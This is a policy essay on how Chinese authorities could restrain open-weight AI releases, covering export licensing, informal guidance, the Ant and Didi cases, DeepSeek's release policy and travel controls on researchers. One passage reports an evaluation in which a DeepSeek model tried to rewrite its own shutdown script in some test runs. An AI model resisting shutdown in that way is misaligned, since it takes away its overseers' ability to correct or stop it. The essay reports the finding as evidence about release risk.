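The vouchers pay for computing whether or not the developer publishes the result. A city could therefore keep supporting a company that Beijing had told to keep its weights private, and the company could keep growing there. Hangzhou's funds, as shareholders, also gain when Z.ai becomes more valuable, even if it doesn't publish its weights. If Z.ai kept GLM-5.4 closed, it would be the only seller of a popular model, and its share price might even rise. Local governments have a strong interest in their developers' survival but a much weaker one in any particular open release.

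### Who handles an export licence

Chinese ministries and provinces have the same rank, so neither can issue binding orders to the other. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described this system in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects that included the Three Gorges Dam. Large projects needed the consent of many ministries and provinces, and officials spent years bargaining over them. Only the top leaders could impose a decision when they disagreed. Lieberthal later called the system "fragmented authoritarianism".

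They were writing about the 1980s, and Xi has since concentrated far more power at the centre. But the basic structure remains. A provincial commerce department takes professional guidance from MOFCOM, while the provincial government controls its budget and staff.

These departments have a formal role in technology exports. Under rules from 2009, a company that wants to export a restricted technology first applies to the commerce department of its province, or of its city if it is in Beijing or Shanghai. That department reviews the trade side and its science and technology counterpart reviews the technology, within 30 working days. If they approve, the company can negotiate with its buyer, sign a contract and submit it to get the export licence. This last step takes up to 15 more working days, so the official steps alone can take nine weeks. ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce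 bureau under this process in September 2020, after MOFCOM restricted the technology behind TikTok.

If the ministries keep this procedure for model weights, DeepSeek and Alibaba would apply in Zhejiang, MiniMax in Shanghai, and Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing. Z.ai's application would be awkward because Beijing's commerce bureau would be reviewing an export by a company in which the city's own funds have a stake. The bureau doesn't manage those funds, but both answer to the same mayor.

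A sympathetic bureau could help a developer by accepting the company's description of its model without asking for tests, and by approving the application without drawing MOFCOM's attention to it. This help would matter most for ordinary licences. Under MOFCOM's October draft, open releases would get automatic licences, which leave local officials little to decide, and the ministry hasn't made clear whether provinces would handle them at all. MiniMax said its October registration was with MOFCOM, so the ministry may prefer to deal with well-known developers itself.

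A sympathetic local bureau could help a developer only while nobody in Beijing was paying attention to the model. If MOFCOM decided to stop the developer, the bureau couldn't protect it, because the ministry could ask for the file or require a separate licence under the Export Control Law.

### The ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a good test of whether local governments obey an order that costs them money. Bitcoin miners run computers day and night to earn new coins, and electricity is their main expense. Several provinces had more power than they could use and were glad to sell it. Sichuan set up special zones from 2019 for industries that would use its rainy-season surplus of hydropower, and miners moved in. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang offered cheap coal power.

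On 21 May 2021, a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia, which had already begun closing mines after missing national energy targets, published draft penalties four days later. On 9 June, Qinghai and a prefecture in Xinjiang ordered mines to shut. Sichuan hesitated longest. Its energy regulators met on 2 June to discuss how a shutdown would affect the province's surplus power, and some miners hoped to stay until the end of the rainy season. On 18 June, the province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days.

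The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge tracked China's share of the computing power used for mining worldwide.

| Month | China's measured share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The figure of zero is certainly too low. Cambridge located miners by their internet addresses, using data from a few large mining pools, and miners in China could use foreign addresses to hide their location. The researchers thought many had done this over the summer and then become less careful, which would explain the sudden jump in September.

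Most of the fall was real, however. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network can be estimated without knowing where the miners are, and it dropped by about half between mid-May and early July, roughly as much as it would have if nearly all the Chinese mines had switched off. Some then restarted in secret or moved abroad. By January 2022, China's measured share was back to about half its level before the ban. Mining in China never disappeared, and the data company Hashrate Index put the country's share at 14% in October 2025.

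Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, hid cryptocurrency mining from Beijing for several years. He gave a mining company subsidies and a secure power supply, and had officials falsify statistics to disguise how much electricity it used. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Bribery was a large part of the case, so the sentence doesn't show how severely an official would be punished only for protecting a company. But the abuse-of-power charge concerned the mining, and other local leaders will have noticed that.

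The provinces courted cryptocurrency miners for years despite obvious disapproval in Beijing, where the planning ministry had proposed as early as 2019 to list mining as an industry to eliminate. They obeyed within a month once they received a clear order from a high enough level.

### Why a model release is harder to stop

Slow local enforcement matters more for open-weight releases than it did for bitcoin mining. A bitcoin mine has to keep running to make money, so although Sichuan closed its mines a month after the order, it still stopped nearly all the mining they would otherwise have done. A developer needs to publish its weights only once. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after its launch, so officials who started on launch day and took as long as Sichuan did would have been almost three weeks late.

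Partial enforcement would also achieve much less against open-weight releases than it did against cryptocurrency mining. Cutting mining by half saved a great deal of electricity, but if officials stopped half of the developers with a dangerous model, the public would still have such a model from the other half.

Cryptocurrency mines are also easier to find than uploads of model weights. A large mine uses as much power as a town, so an inspector can spot it in the grid company's records unless someone has falsified them. A 1.5-terabyte upload looks like ordinary traffic for a technology company and leaves no building full of machines to inspect.

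In other ways, though, Beijing would find AI releases easier to stop than cryptocurrency mining. To shut down the mines, it had to find thousands of miners, many of them anonymous, in remote parts of the country, and it needed provinces to cut off their electricity. Only a handful of companies can train a model like K3, and their founders are famous, so central officials can call them without any help from a province.

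The provinces also had less reason to defend cryptocurrency mining than they have to defend AI developers. Mining created few jobs, and no national plan promoted it. An official who spoke up for an AI developer could quote the State Council's policy on open source. If Beijing had not yet decided, this might get the developer a hearing, and perhaps a delay or an exemption. Quoting the policy would be a much weaker defence for an official who had ignored a direct order.

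### When a local shareholder speaks for Beijing

Local state investors could also make an order easier to enforce. Their managers answer to a city or district government, whose leaders owe their posts to the Party. If the central government wanted Z.ai to hold back a model, it could ask Beijing's Party secretary to arrange it, and the secretary could pass the request through an investor that had backed the company when few others would.

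Such an investor would know whom to call and what the company needed from the city. It might also explain the order better than a ministry could, or suggest a compromise such as releasing a smaller model. Hangzhou could also do this with Z.ai, through its construction group or the venture fund they share. Neither city would have to use its few shareholder votes.

It is hard to say how often this happens, since neither side would have much reason to publicise it. Local officials have more to gain from passing on such a message than from withholding it. A district leader who obstructed an explicit order would risk their career, or worse, to protect one release by a company that would probably survive without it. Staying quiet before there is an order is much less risky. For example, the leader could avoid telling anyone in Beijing that a local developer's next model is unusually good at hacking.

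Working through local governments would be most useful with Z.ai, which has taken money from many cities. It would add little at MiniMax, where the founders have most of the votes, and less at DeepSeek, which doesn't need Hangzhou's money. China Mobile and China Telecom, which both answer to the central government, are now better placed than Hangzhou to pass a message to Liang.

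## Pressure on a developer short of a formal ban

An official who wants a company to hold back a model may only need to phone the founder. The founder knows that the same government decides whether the company can sell shares, buy foreign chips and keep its chatbot online. In 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's $34 billion share sale two days before trading was due to start, which is some of the best evidence that Beijing can get its way with a large technology company. But in 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with a listing that officials had reportedly advised it to delay. Officials punished Didi and eventually got the listing reversed, but they couldn't reverse the release of a model whose weights had already been published.

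### What the state can give or withhold

Chinese AI developers depend on the state in different ways.

| What a developer needs | Who controls it | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A stock listing | Securities regulator and exchanges | Developers that have yet to list |
| Foreign AI chips | Planning ministry and customs | Most developers that train large models |
| State customers | Ministries, cities and state-owned companies | Z.ai |
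| A public chatbot in China | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| The founder's freedom | Police and Party investigators | Any founder who lives in China |

A mainland company must register with the securities regulator to list in Shanghai and file with it to list in Hong Kong or New York. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed in Hong Kong, so the regulator has less power over them than over a company still waiting for approval.

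Chips give officials more lasting power because developers keep needing new ones. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that officials had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, and that the planning ministry was still settling the conditions. Officials who can delay such a purchase can slow a developer's next model, which may hurt the developer more than a fine would. Developers that rent chips abroad are less vulnerable.

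The state is an important customer for some developers and almost irrelevant to others. Z.ai earned more than four-fifths of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, and its customers include public bodies and state-owned companies. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue abroad, so it would be hurt much less if Chinese ministries bought from someone else.

Founders also have to consider their own safety. Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged many of China's biggest technology deals, disappeared in February 2023. Bao's company later said that Bao was cooperating with an investigation, and news organisations reported Bao's release only in August 2025. Officials can also stop founders from leaving the country. Founders may fear detention even though there is no public evidence that officials have detained an AI founder over a model release.

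These powers work only if the developer expects to lose more than it gains by publishing, because none of them physically prevents anyone from uploading a file.

### How informal guidance works

Chinese regulators often call executives in for a meeting known as a *yuetan*, roughly "an appointment to talk". They may announce the meeting or keep it private. The officials describe a problem and suggest what the company should do, such as inspecting its own systems or postponing a plan. The company then usually reports what it has changed. Officials can also give advice over the phone and leave no written record.

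Informal advice is faster for officials than making a rule, and they don't have to show that a law covers the case. They can also avoid publicity. If a developer quietly agreed to wait, MOFCOM wouldn't have to break its promise of automatic licences for open releases. The company can't easily challenge the advice in court, because there is no formal decision to contest.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips illustrates how far such guidance can go. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, but persistent technical problems delayed the model. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. If the report is right, DeepSeek was willing to lose months to satisfy officials but gave up training on Huawei's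 chips when they didn't work. A request not to publish would be much easier to obey, since it requires no engineering.

The main weakness of informal guidance is that companies have to guess how serious it is. A suggestion to "consider waiting" might be an order from the top leadership or the opinion of one cautious department, and another department may want the opposite. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that this makes Chinese technology regulation volatile: problems build up while regulators are lenient, top leaders notice late, and the agencies below them then rush to punish companies.

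Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the balance between control and growth in China's AI policy has shifted with how leaders see the country's technological capabilities and economic position. By their account, tighter control becomes more likely as Chinese models catch up with American ones and leaders grow more confident. A developer used to looser control might then take a serious warning too lightly.

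### Ant's halted listing

Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering in history. The securities regulator approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October.

Three days later, in a speech in Shanghai, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and criticised regulators for holding back innovation. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators called in Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to put up at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Only about 2% of the loans Ant had arranged were on its own books.

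The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, citing the meeting and the change in regulation. Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing and refunded investors. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing. Regulators had real reasons to worry about Ant's lending, so the speech may have affected when they acted more than what they did.

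Other penalties followed over nearly three years. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion). Ant still hadn't listed, and that month it offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

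Beijing suspended Ant's IPO ten days after Ma's speech. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, so officials who moved as fast as they did with Ant could have intervened in time. The Ant case also shows that an approval gives a company little protection once the leadership objects, and the same may be true of MOFCOM's automatic licences.

Ant Group couldn't list its shares without the exchange, which answers to the state, so officials could have stopped the listing even if Jack Ma had refused to cooperate. A developer, however, can upload weights to an American host without help from any Chinese institution, so officials would need the founder to comply to stop a release.

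### Didi's listing in New York

Didi ran China's dominant ride-hailing app and held detailed records of where people travelled. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested weeks before Didi's planned New York listing that the company delay it and examine its network security. The CAC didn't order Didi to stop. Didi's investors wanted to sell, and its shares began trading on 30 June 2021 after the company raised $4.4 billion.

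The response began two days later:

- On 2 July 2021 the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users.
- On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and 25 related apps followed on 9 July.
- On 16 July officials from seven government bodies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, began an inspection at Didi's offices.
- In December Didi announced that it would leave the New York exchange, and it did so in June 2022.
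- On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for mishandling data and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each.

Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, eighteen months after the ban. Its shares sold for $14 at the listing and were worth a little over $2 when the company delisted from New York. Shareholders lost more than $50 billion, over 40 times the fine. Some of that loss had other causes, since Chinese internet shares generally fell by about half over the same period.

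Didi said it hadn't known before the listing that the CAC would open a review. This may well be true, because officials can suggest that a company wait without saying what will happen if it doesn't. Either way, informal guidance failed to prevent the listing. ByteDance had reportedly received warnings about data security that spring and shelved its own plans to list. Didi's investors may have been impatient, or ByteDance may have taken the officials more seriously.

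### Punishment after publication

Officials could fix much of what worried them about Didi's listing. The company left the American exchange, inspectors examined its data, and the CAC blocked it from adding new users until it changed its practices. Didi kept the $4.4 billion it had raised, but officials had objected to the security risks, not the money.

If officials punished a developer in the same way for publishing weights, they could close its chatbot, cut off its chips and force out its founder. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have it, so the punishment could only discourage the company or its rivals from publishing another one.

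Punishing one developer for a release would probably discourage others quite effectively. Around a week after Didi's listing, the Chinese medical-data company LinkDoc shelved its own New York offering. From February 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China required any platform with personal data on more than a million users to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad, a step it had only suggested to Didi.

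The leading AI developers have a lot to lose, and their founders have seen what happened to Ma and Didi, so they are likely to ask officials before doing anything risky. MiniMax registered models with MOFCOM that it had already released, which is consistent with this caution. A developer that asks first also gives officials the warning they need to act early.

Deterrence works less well on people with little to lose, such as a startup about to run out of money or an employee who has decided to leak a model. It also doesn't work on a developer who doesn't know that officials would object. Officials could tolerate one unwanted stock listing while they corrected it, but one such release would be enough to make a capability widely available.

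Beijing would also have to decide how severely to punish a company that it needs. The regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2022 helped wipe out much of the value of China's technology companies, and officials later promised the industry more predictable treatment. DeepSeek is now a source of national pride and an important customer for Chinese chipmakers. A founder might reasonably expect lighter punishment than Didi received, though relying on that would be dangerous.

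### DeepSeek's own release policy

DeepSeek already has a procedure that could keep a model's weights private without an official order. Its policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model can be approved for online use but not for open release.

Under the policy, testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the safeguards available on a given channel reduce the risk enough. The last question can lead to different outcomes for the two approvals, because DeepSeek tests downloadable models without the filters it uses on its own servers.

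DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, according to 智东西, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that, in one scenario, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. A single scenario doesn't establish how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it shows that API test results can understate the risk from the weights.

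DeepSeek then sets the model's level for each kind of risk: L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, L3 if it at least matches the best closed ones, and L2 if it falls in between. DeepSeek needs the ethics committee's approval to release the weights of an L2 or L3 model.

Before publishing an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider releasing it in stages and must favor safety measures that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one measure that should last.

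For an L3 model, DeepSeek must document a safety margin below its red lines. If the risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities.

DeepSeek's flagship models will probably be rated L2 for hacking more often than L3, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, according to UK AISI estimates. If so, most high-profile releases will need the committee's approval, but the committee will seldom need to apply the strictest test.

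### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

The levels are relative, so a model's level can change when another developer releases a model. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 70, and a new DeepSeek model scores 45. The DeepSeek model is L2, so the committee must approve its release. If Moonshot then publishes an open model that scores 50, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

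This makes some sense, since a second model of the same strength gives attackers less than the first one did. But every strong release by a competitor also makes it easier for DeepSeek to release its next model. If several companies followed such a policy, open models could become steadily more dangerous without any one release seeming to make much difference. DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's "cumulative contribution" to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which might reveal this problem, but the policy lets them decide how much weight to give each.

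Officials could also affect DeepSeek's decision by pressing Moonshot to withhold its model. If Moonshot agreed, DeepSeek's model would stay at L2 and still need the committee's approval.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The company therefore has wide discretion over which tests to use and how large a safety margin to require. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a product team to rush a release. But the committee includes people from the product and operations teams.

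DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, including a summary of the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. An unreleased model would have no card, so outsiders might not learn that the committee had rejected it, or even that it existed.

### Signs of state involvement

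Accounts of the policy don't mention any role for officials in release decisions, but DeepSeek's ethics committee resembles one that Chinese law already requires. National rules on ethics reviews in science, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee of at least seven people with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and, according to Yicai Global, a chair and two vice-chairs. However, the national rules require some members from outside the organisation, while DeepSeek invites outside experts only when it needs them.

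The Beijing News reported that the industry ministry was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities by August 2026, so DeepSeek may have set up its committee partly to comply with Chinese rules. That would be ordinary regulatory influence, and it wouldn't show that anyone in government decides which weights the committee approves.

DeepSeek's red lines also draw on a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. This could help officials in a dispute with DeepSeek, since their own experts would know the standard the company had promised to meet.

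European law may explain the policy at least as well as pressure from Beijing. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers almost the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers who follow the code also publish a summary of their safety framework in some cases, and DeepSeek's document is a summary. The company has many users in Europe, so it has good reason to follow European rules.

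Chinese officials could still use the policy, whoever DeepSeek wrote it for. An official who wanted to stop a release could ask the committee to look again at the safety margin. DeepSeek could then announce that the model had failed an internal review, or announce nothing, and nobody outside would know about the request.

### Closing a model to make money

Companies also have ordinary business reasons to keep their best models closed. A developer that publishes its weights has to compete with other providers selling the same model, and some of them may have cheaper chips or electricity. Meinhardt and colleagues judged in December 2025 that it was still uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models for open models would work in the long run.

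The search company Baidu has repeatedly changed its position on open models. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that they would keep falling further behind closed ones. Then DeepSeek released R1, and within weeks Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models, which it did in June 2025. In November it launched the larger Ernie 5.0 as a closed model. Competition is enough to explain these decisions. Baidu needed to win back developers when it opened Ernie 4.5, and by November it had a stronger model to sell.

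Alibaba's decision to close and later reopen its best Qwen models has a similar explanation. ByteDance already has a huge chatbot audience and a cloud business to sell its models through, so it gains less from the publicity of an open release.

Many developers now sell access first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. Until the weights are published, the developer is the only seller and can fix problems that its first customers find. If an official asked for a few more weeks, the delay would look much like an ordinary commercial one.

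### Telling business decisions from official pressure

Outsiders can sometimes infer why a company kept its weights private. If several rivals postponed their releases in the same week, an official request would be more likely than a coincidence. If one company closed its model and raised the price of its API, a business motive would be more likely. A developer that stopped selling a model both at home and abroad would probably be worried about misuse, since it would be giving up revenue.

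These clues are weak. Companies watch one another and may all delay because of the same new American model. A company that withheld its weights at an official's request could also raise its prices, since competitors could no longer sell the same model.

Companies seldom publish evidence that would show whether officials pressured them over a release. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a 2025 South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for serious risks without releasing the results. They wrote that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential. DeepSeek has become more open since then, but a company that fears officials has reason not to publicise its dealings with them. Z.ai and MiniMax must tell the Hong Kong exchange about important developments,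 but either could truthfully attribute a delay to safety or product planning.

A decision can also have several causes. Kotasthane and colleagues make this point about why China gives its models away, and it applies equally to withholding them. Alibaba's managers might want to protect cloud revenue and also know that MOFCOM had been asking about foreign access in the summer of 2026. They could close a model for both reasons before any official asked them to. The government would then have influenced the decision without any call or meeting for a reporter to discover.

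The known cases therefore give a distorted picture of how often informal pressure succeeds. Didi's case is well known because the company went ahead with its listing, while ByteDance's shelved listing became public only through press reports. Some Chinese developers may already have quietly withheld a model at an official's request. Outsiders may also suspect government pressure whenever a company closes a model, though the company may just want to charge more for it. If Z.ai opens the weights of GLM-5.4 in January, its customers probably won't know whether an official asked for the delay.

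## Researchers' freedom to leave and controls on their travel

The police and the ministries have far more power over the people who build AI models if those people can't leave China. Since early 2025 the Chinese state has reportedly made it harder for leading AI researchers to travel, and since September 2026 it has had an explicit power to ban people from leaving if they break technology export rules. These restrictions may also lead some researchers to emigrate early or stay abroad.

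### What a departing researcher takes along

A researcher who moves from Hangzhou to San Francisco takes useful knowledge, such as which training data helped, which settings ruined a long training run, and which ideas worked on a small model but failed on a large one. Papers tend to leave out the failures, so a new employer can save months of computing by hiring someone who remembers them.

A researcher who leaves China doesn't take the right to publish a model with them, because the weights belong to the developer. A thief could carry the weights out, since even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive. But a thief who has a copy doesn't need to travel to upload it.

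Emigration indirectly limits the state's ability to stop releases. If controls drove away the people who build Chinese models, the models would fall behind, and Beijing would lose much of what it hopes to gain from open source. Some of those people might also build a similar model in a country where MOFCOM can't stop its release, though they would need money and many chips. How much officials should worry depends on how many researchers are inclined to leave.

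### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed evidence on one company, DeepSeek, comes from Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found the institutions that 201 of them had listed on their publications over the years.

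Just over half of the 201 researchers had been only at Chinese institutions. About a quarter had been at an American institution, most of them for a single year. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were at institutions in China and 15 were at institutions in the United States.

The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
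|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in America also returned to China. People who had stayed longer in America were no more likely to remain there.

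These figures are less precise than they look, because many Chinese researchers share a name and Zegart and Johnston describe no check for mistaken identity. Their list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, where people who build language models seldom work. They also record repeated moves between China and America for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who by other accounts studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China.

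The figures for the 31 people credited on every paper are another reason for doubt. In the first study, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, but in the update only 10 did. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so the two groups should be nearly identical. A change in the catalogue is a more likely explanation than several of them gaining foreign experience within a year while working on DeepSeek's models.

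When a catalogue merges two people with the same name, it combines their affiliations in one record, which makes careers look more international than they were. The true share of authors who never left China may therefore be higher than 54%. Matching an author to entirely the wrong person could shift the figure either way.

Author lists are also a poor guide to who works at DeepSeek. The Decoder put the company's staff at about 130 in March 2025, but DeepSeek's V3 paper three months earlier had 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, announced a move in November 2025 to the phone maker Xiaomi, which is also Chinese, so the departure from DeepSeek was not a loss for Beijing.

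### Chinese researchers in America

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked researchers who had already left China. It used a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the papers' 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang used public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites to find out where those 100 were in 2025.

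Of these researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

Hoover's finding that most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors went home is compatible with Carnegie's finding that most Chinese researchers in America stayed. If 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 return to China, 20 of them to the same laboratory, then 90% have stayed, but every American-trained person at that laboratory is a returnee. Hoover studied only people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so it isn't surprising that most of them live in China.

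Neither study measures how many people leave Chinese laboratories for jobs abroad, the figure Beijing would most need before tightening its controls. Sheehan and Zhuang cite the closest evidence, a comparison of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. More researchers with Chinese first degrees also chose to stay in China.

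### Whether controls would drive people away

The evidence suggests Beijing can restrict travel without an immediate exodus of researchers. Most of DeepSeek's authors trained in China, and a researcher no longer has to emigrate to work on a leading model. America has also become less welcoming to Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays and searches of researchers' devices at the border, and they cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese university researchers reported feeling racially profiled by the American government.

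But averages don't show how much a few people matter. One of Carnegie's ten returnees was Yang Zhilin, who completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. If Yang had not returned, Kimi K3 might not exist. In Hoover's update, the authors with American experience had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each. Misidentified authors may have inflated that number, but people with foreign degrees and contacts could clearly find work abroad most easily.

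Exit controls may do more to keep Chinese researchers abroad from returning than to make others leave. Someone like Yang, finishing a doctorate in Pittsburgh today, has to consider that founding a successful startup in Beijing could mean losing the freedom to travel. If that person stays in America, China loses a founder, but the loss wouldn't appear in any count of departures.

Bloomberg similarly concluded that the controls could force ambitious researchers at the start of their careers to choose between staying in China and leaving early, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A 25-year-old engineer who isn't yet important enough to need permission can still leave. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that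 "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

It is too early to tell who is right, because Hoover's data ends with a paper from April 2026 and the strictest reported controls came later. DeepSeek kept adding authors after the first reports of travel restrictions in early 2025, so milder controls evidently didn't stop it from recruiting. For now, fear of losing researchers probably wouldn't stop officials from blocking a single release, though it is a better reason not to keep hundreds of researchers under tight control for years.

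### The evidence for each control

Few of these controls appear in published rules. In the table, "official" means the government has published the measure, "sourced reporting" means journalists cited people with knowledge of it, and "rumour" means nobody has given an identifiable basis for the claim.

| Date | Control or claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials tell AI leaders to avoid visiting America | Sourced reporting |
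| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds key researchers' passports | Sourced reporting |
| May 2026 | Top AI staff at private companies need approval to travel | Sourced reporting |
| July 2026 | Officials discuss treating AI leaks as a national-security offence | Sourced reporting, from one person |
| September 2026 | MOFCOM and other ministries may ban exit for breaches of technology export rules | Official |
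| September 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval | Sourced reporting |
| October 2026 | The family rule is meant to stop whole families from fleeing | Rumour |

### The legal basis for exit bans

China's power to stop researchers from leaving the country predates its concern about language models. Article 12 of its Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if the departure might endanger national security or interests. The departments don't have to show that the person has broken any rule.

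In 2026 the State Council added a more specific power through Order 841, a 19-article regulation that Premier Li Qiang signed and that took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 allows MOFCOM and other central departments to bar a citizen from leaving the country for violating export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences under the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

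The authorities must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban. Under Article 6 they can skip this if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher could therefore learn of a ban at the airport.

Lawyers disagree about whom Article 4 covers. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, write that the authorities can restrict people only for an actual violation, not just because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security centre, interprets the article in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as also covering people who might endanger national security without having broken a particular trade rule. Song and Guan's reading fits the text better. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because officials who can't show a violation can use the 2013 law instead.

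Authorities may also find violations easily, because Chinese law defines technology exports so broadly. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, a portable device or a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care with AI research staff. The CAC has said that the rules target illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), but this does little to reassure an engineer who isn't sure which technical details are controlled.

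Article 4 also lets officials impose exit bans, which suit open-weight releases better than the income-based fines for unlicensed exports because they can target a founder personally and don't depend on the company's revenue. If publishing weights counts as exporting technology, MOFCOM could bar the people responsible for an unlicensed or unregistered release from leaving China, though it would still have to argue that the release might endanger industrial or technological security.

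### Travel advice and passports in 2025

The Wall Street Journal published the first reports about AI leaders in particular. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relayed that officials were telling top entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that America would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018.

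GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* described these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with no official ban. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* said that people who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they returned. WLS-AM, an American radio station, reported that the founder of a major AI startup had cancelled a US visit after government instructions, and that Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris. All these accounts rely on the Journal's reporting, so they don't confirm one another. Liang seldom appears in public and may have had other reasons to decline.

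In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees. According to NDTV's summary, they were mostly research and development staff and needed approval to leave the country. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was responsible, or how many people were affected.

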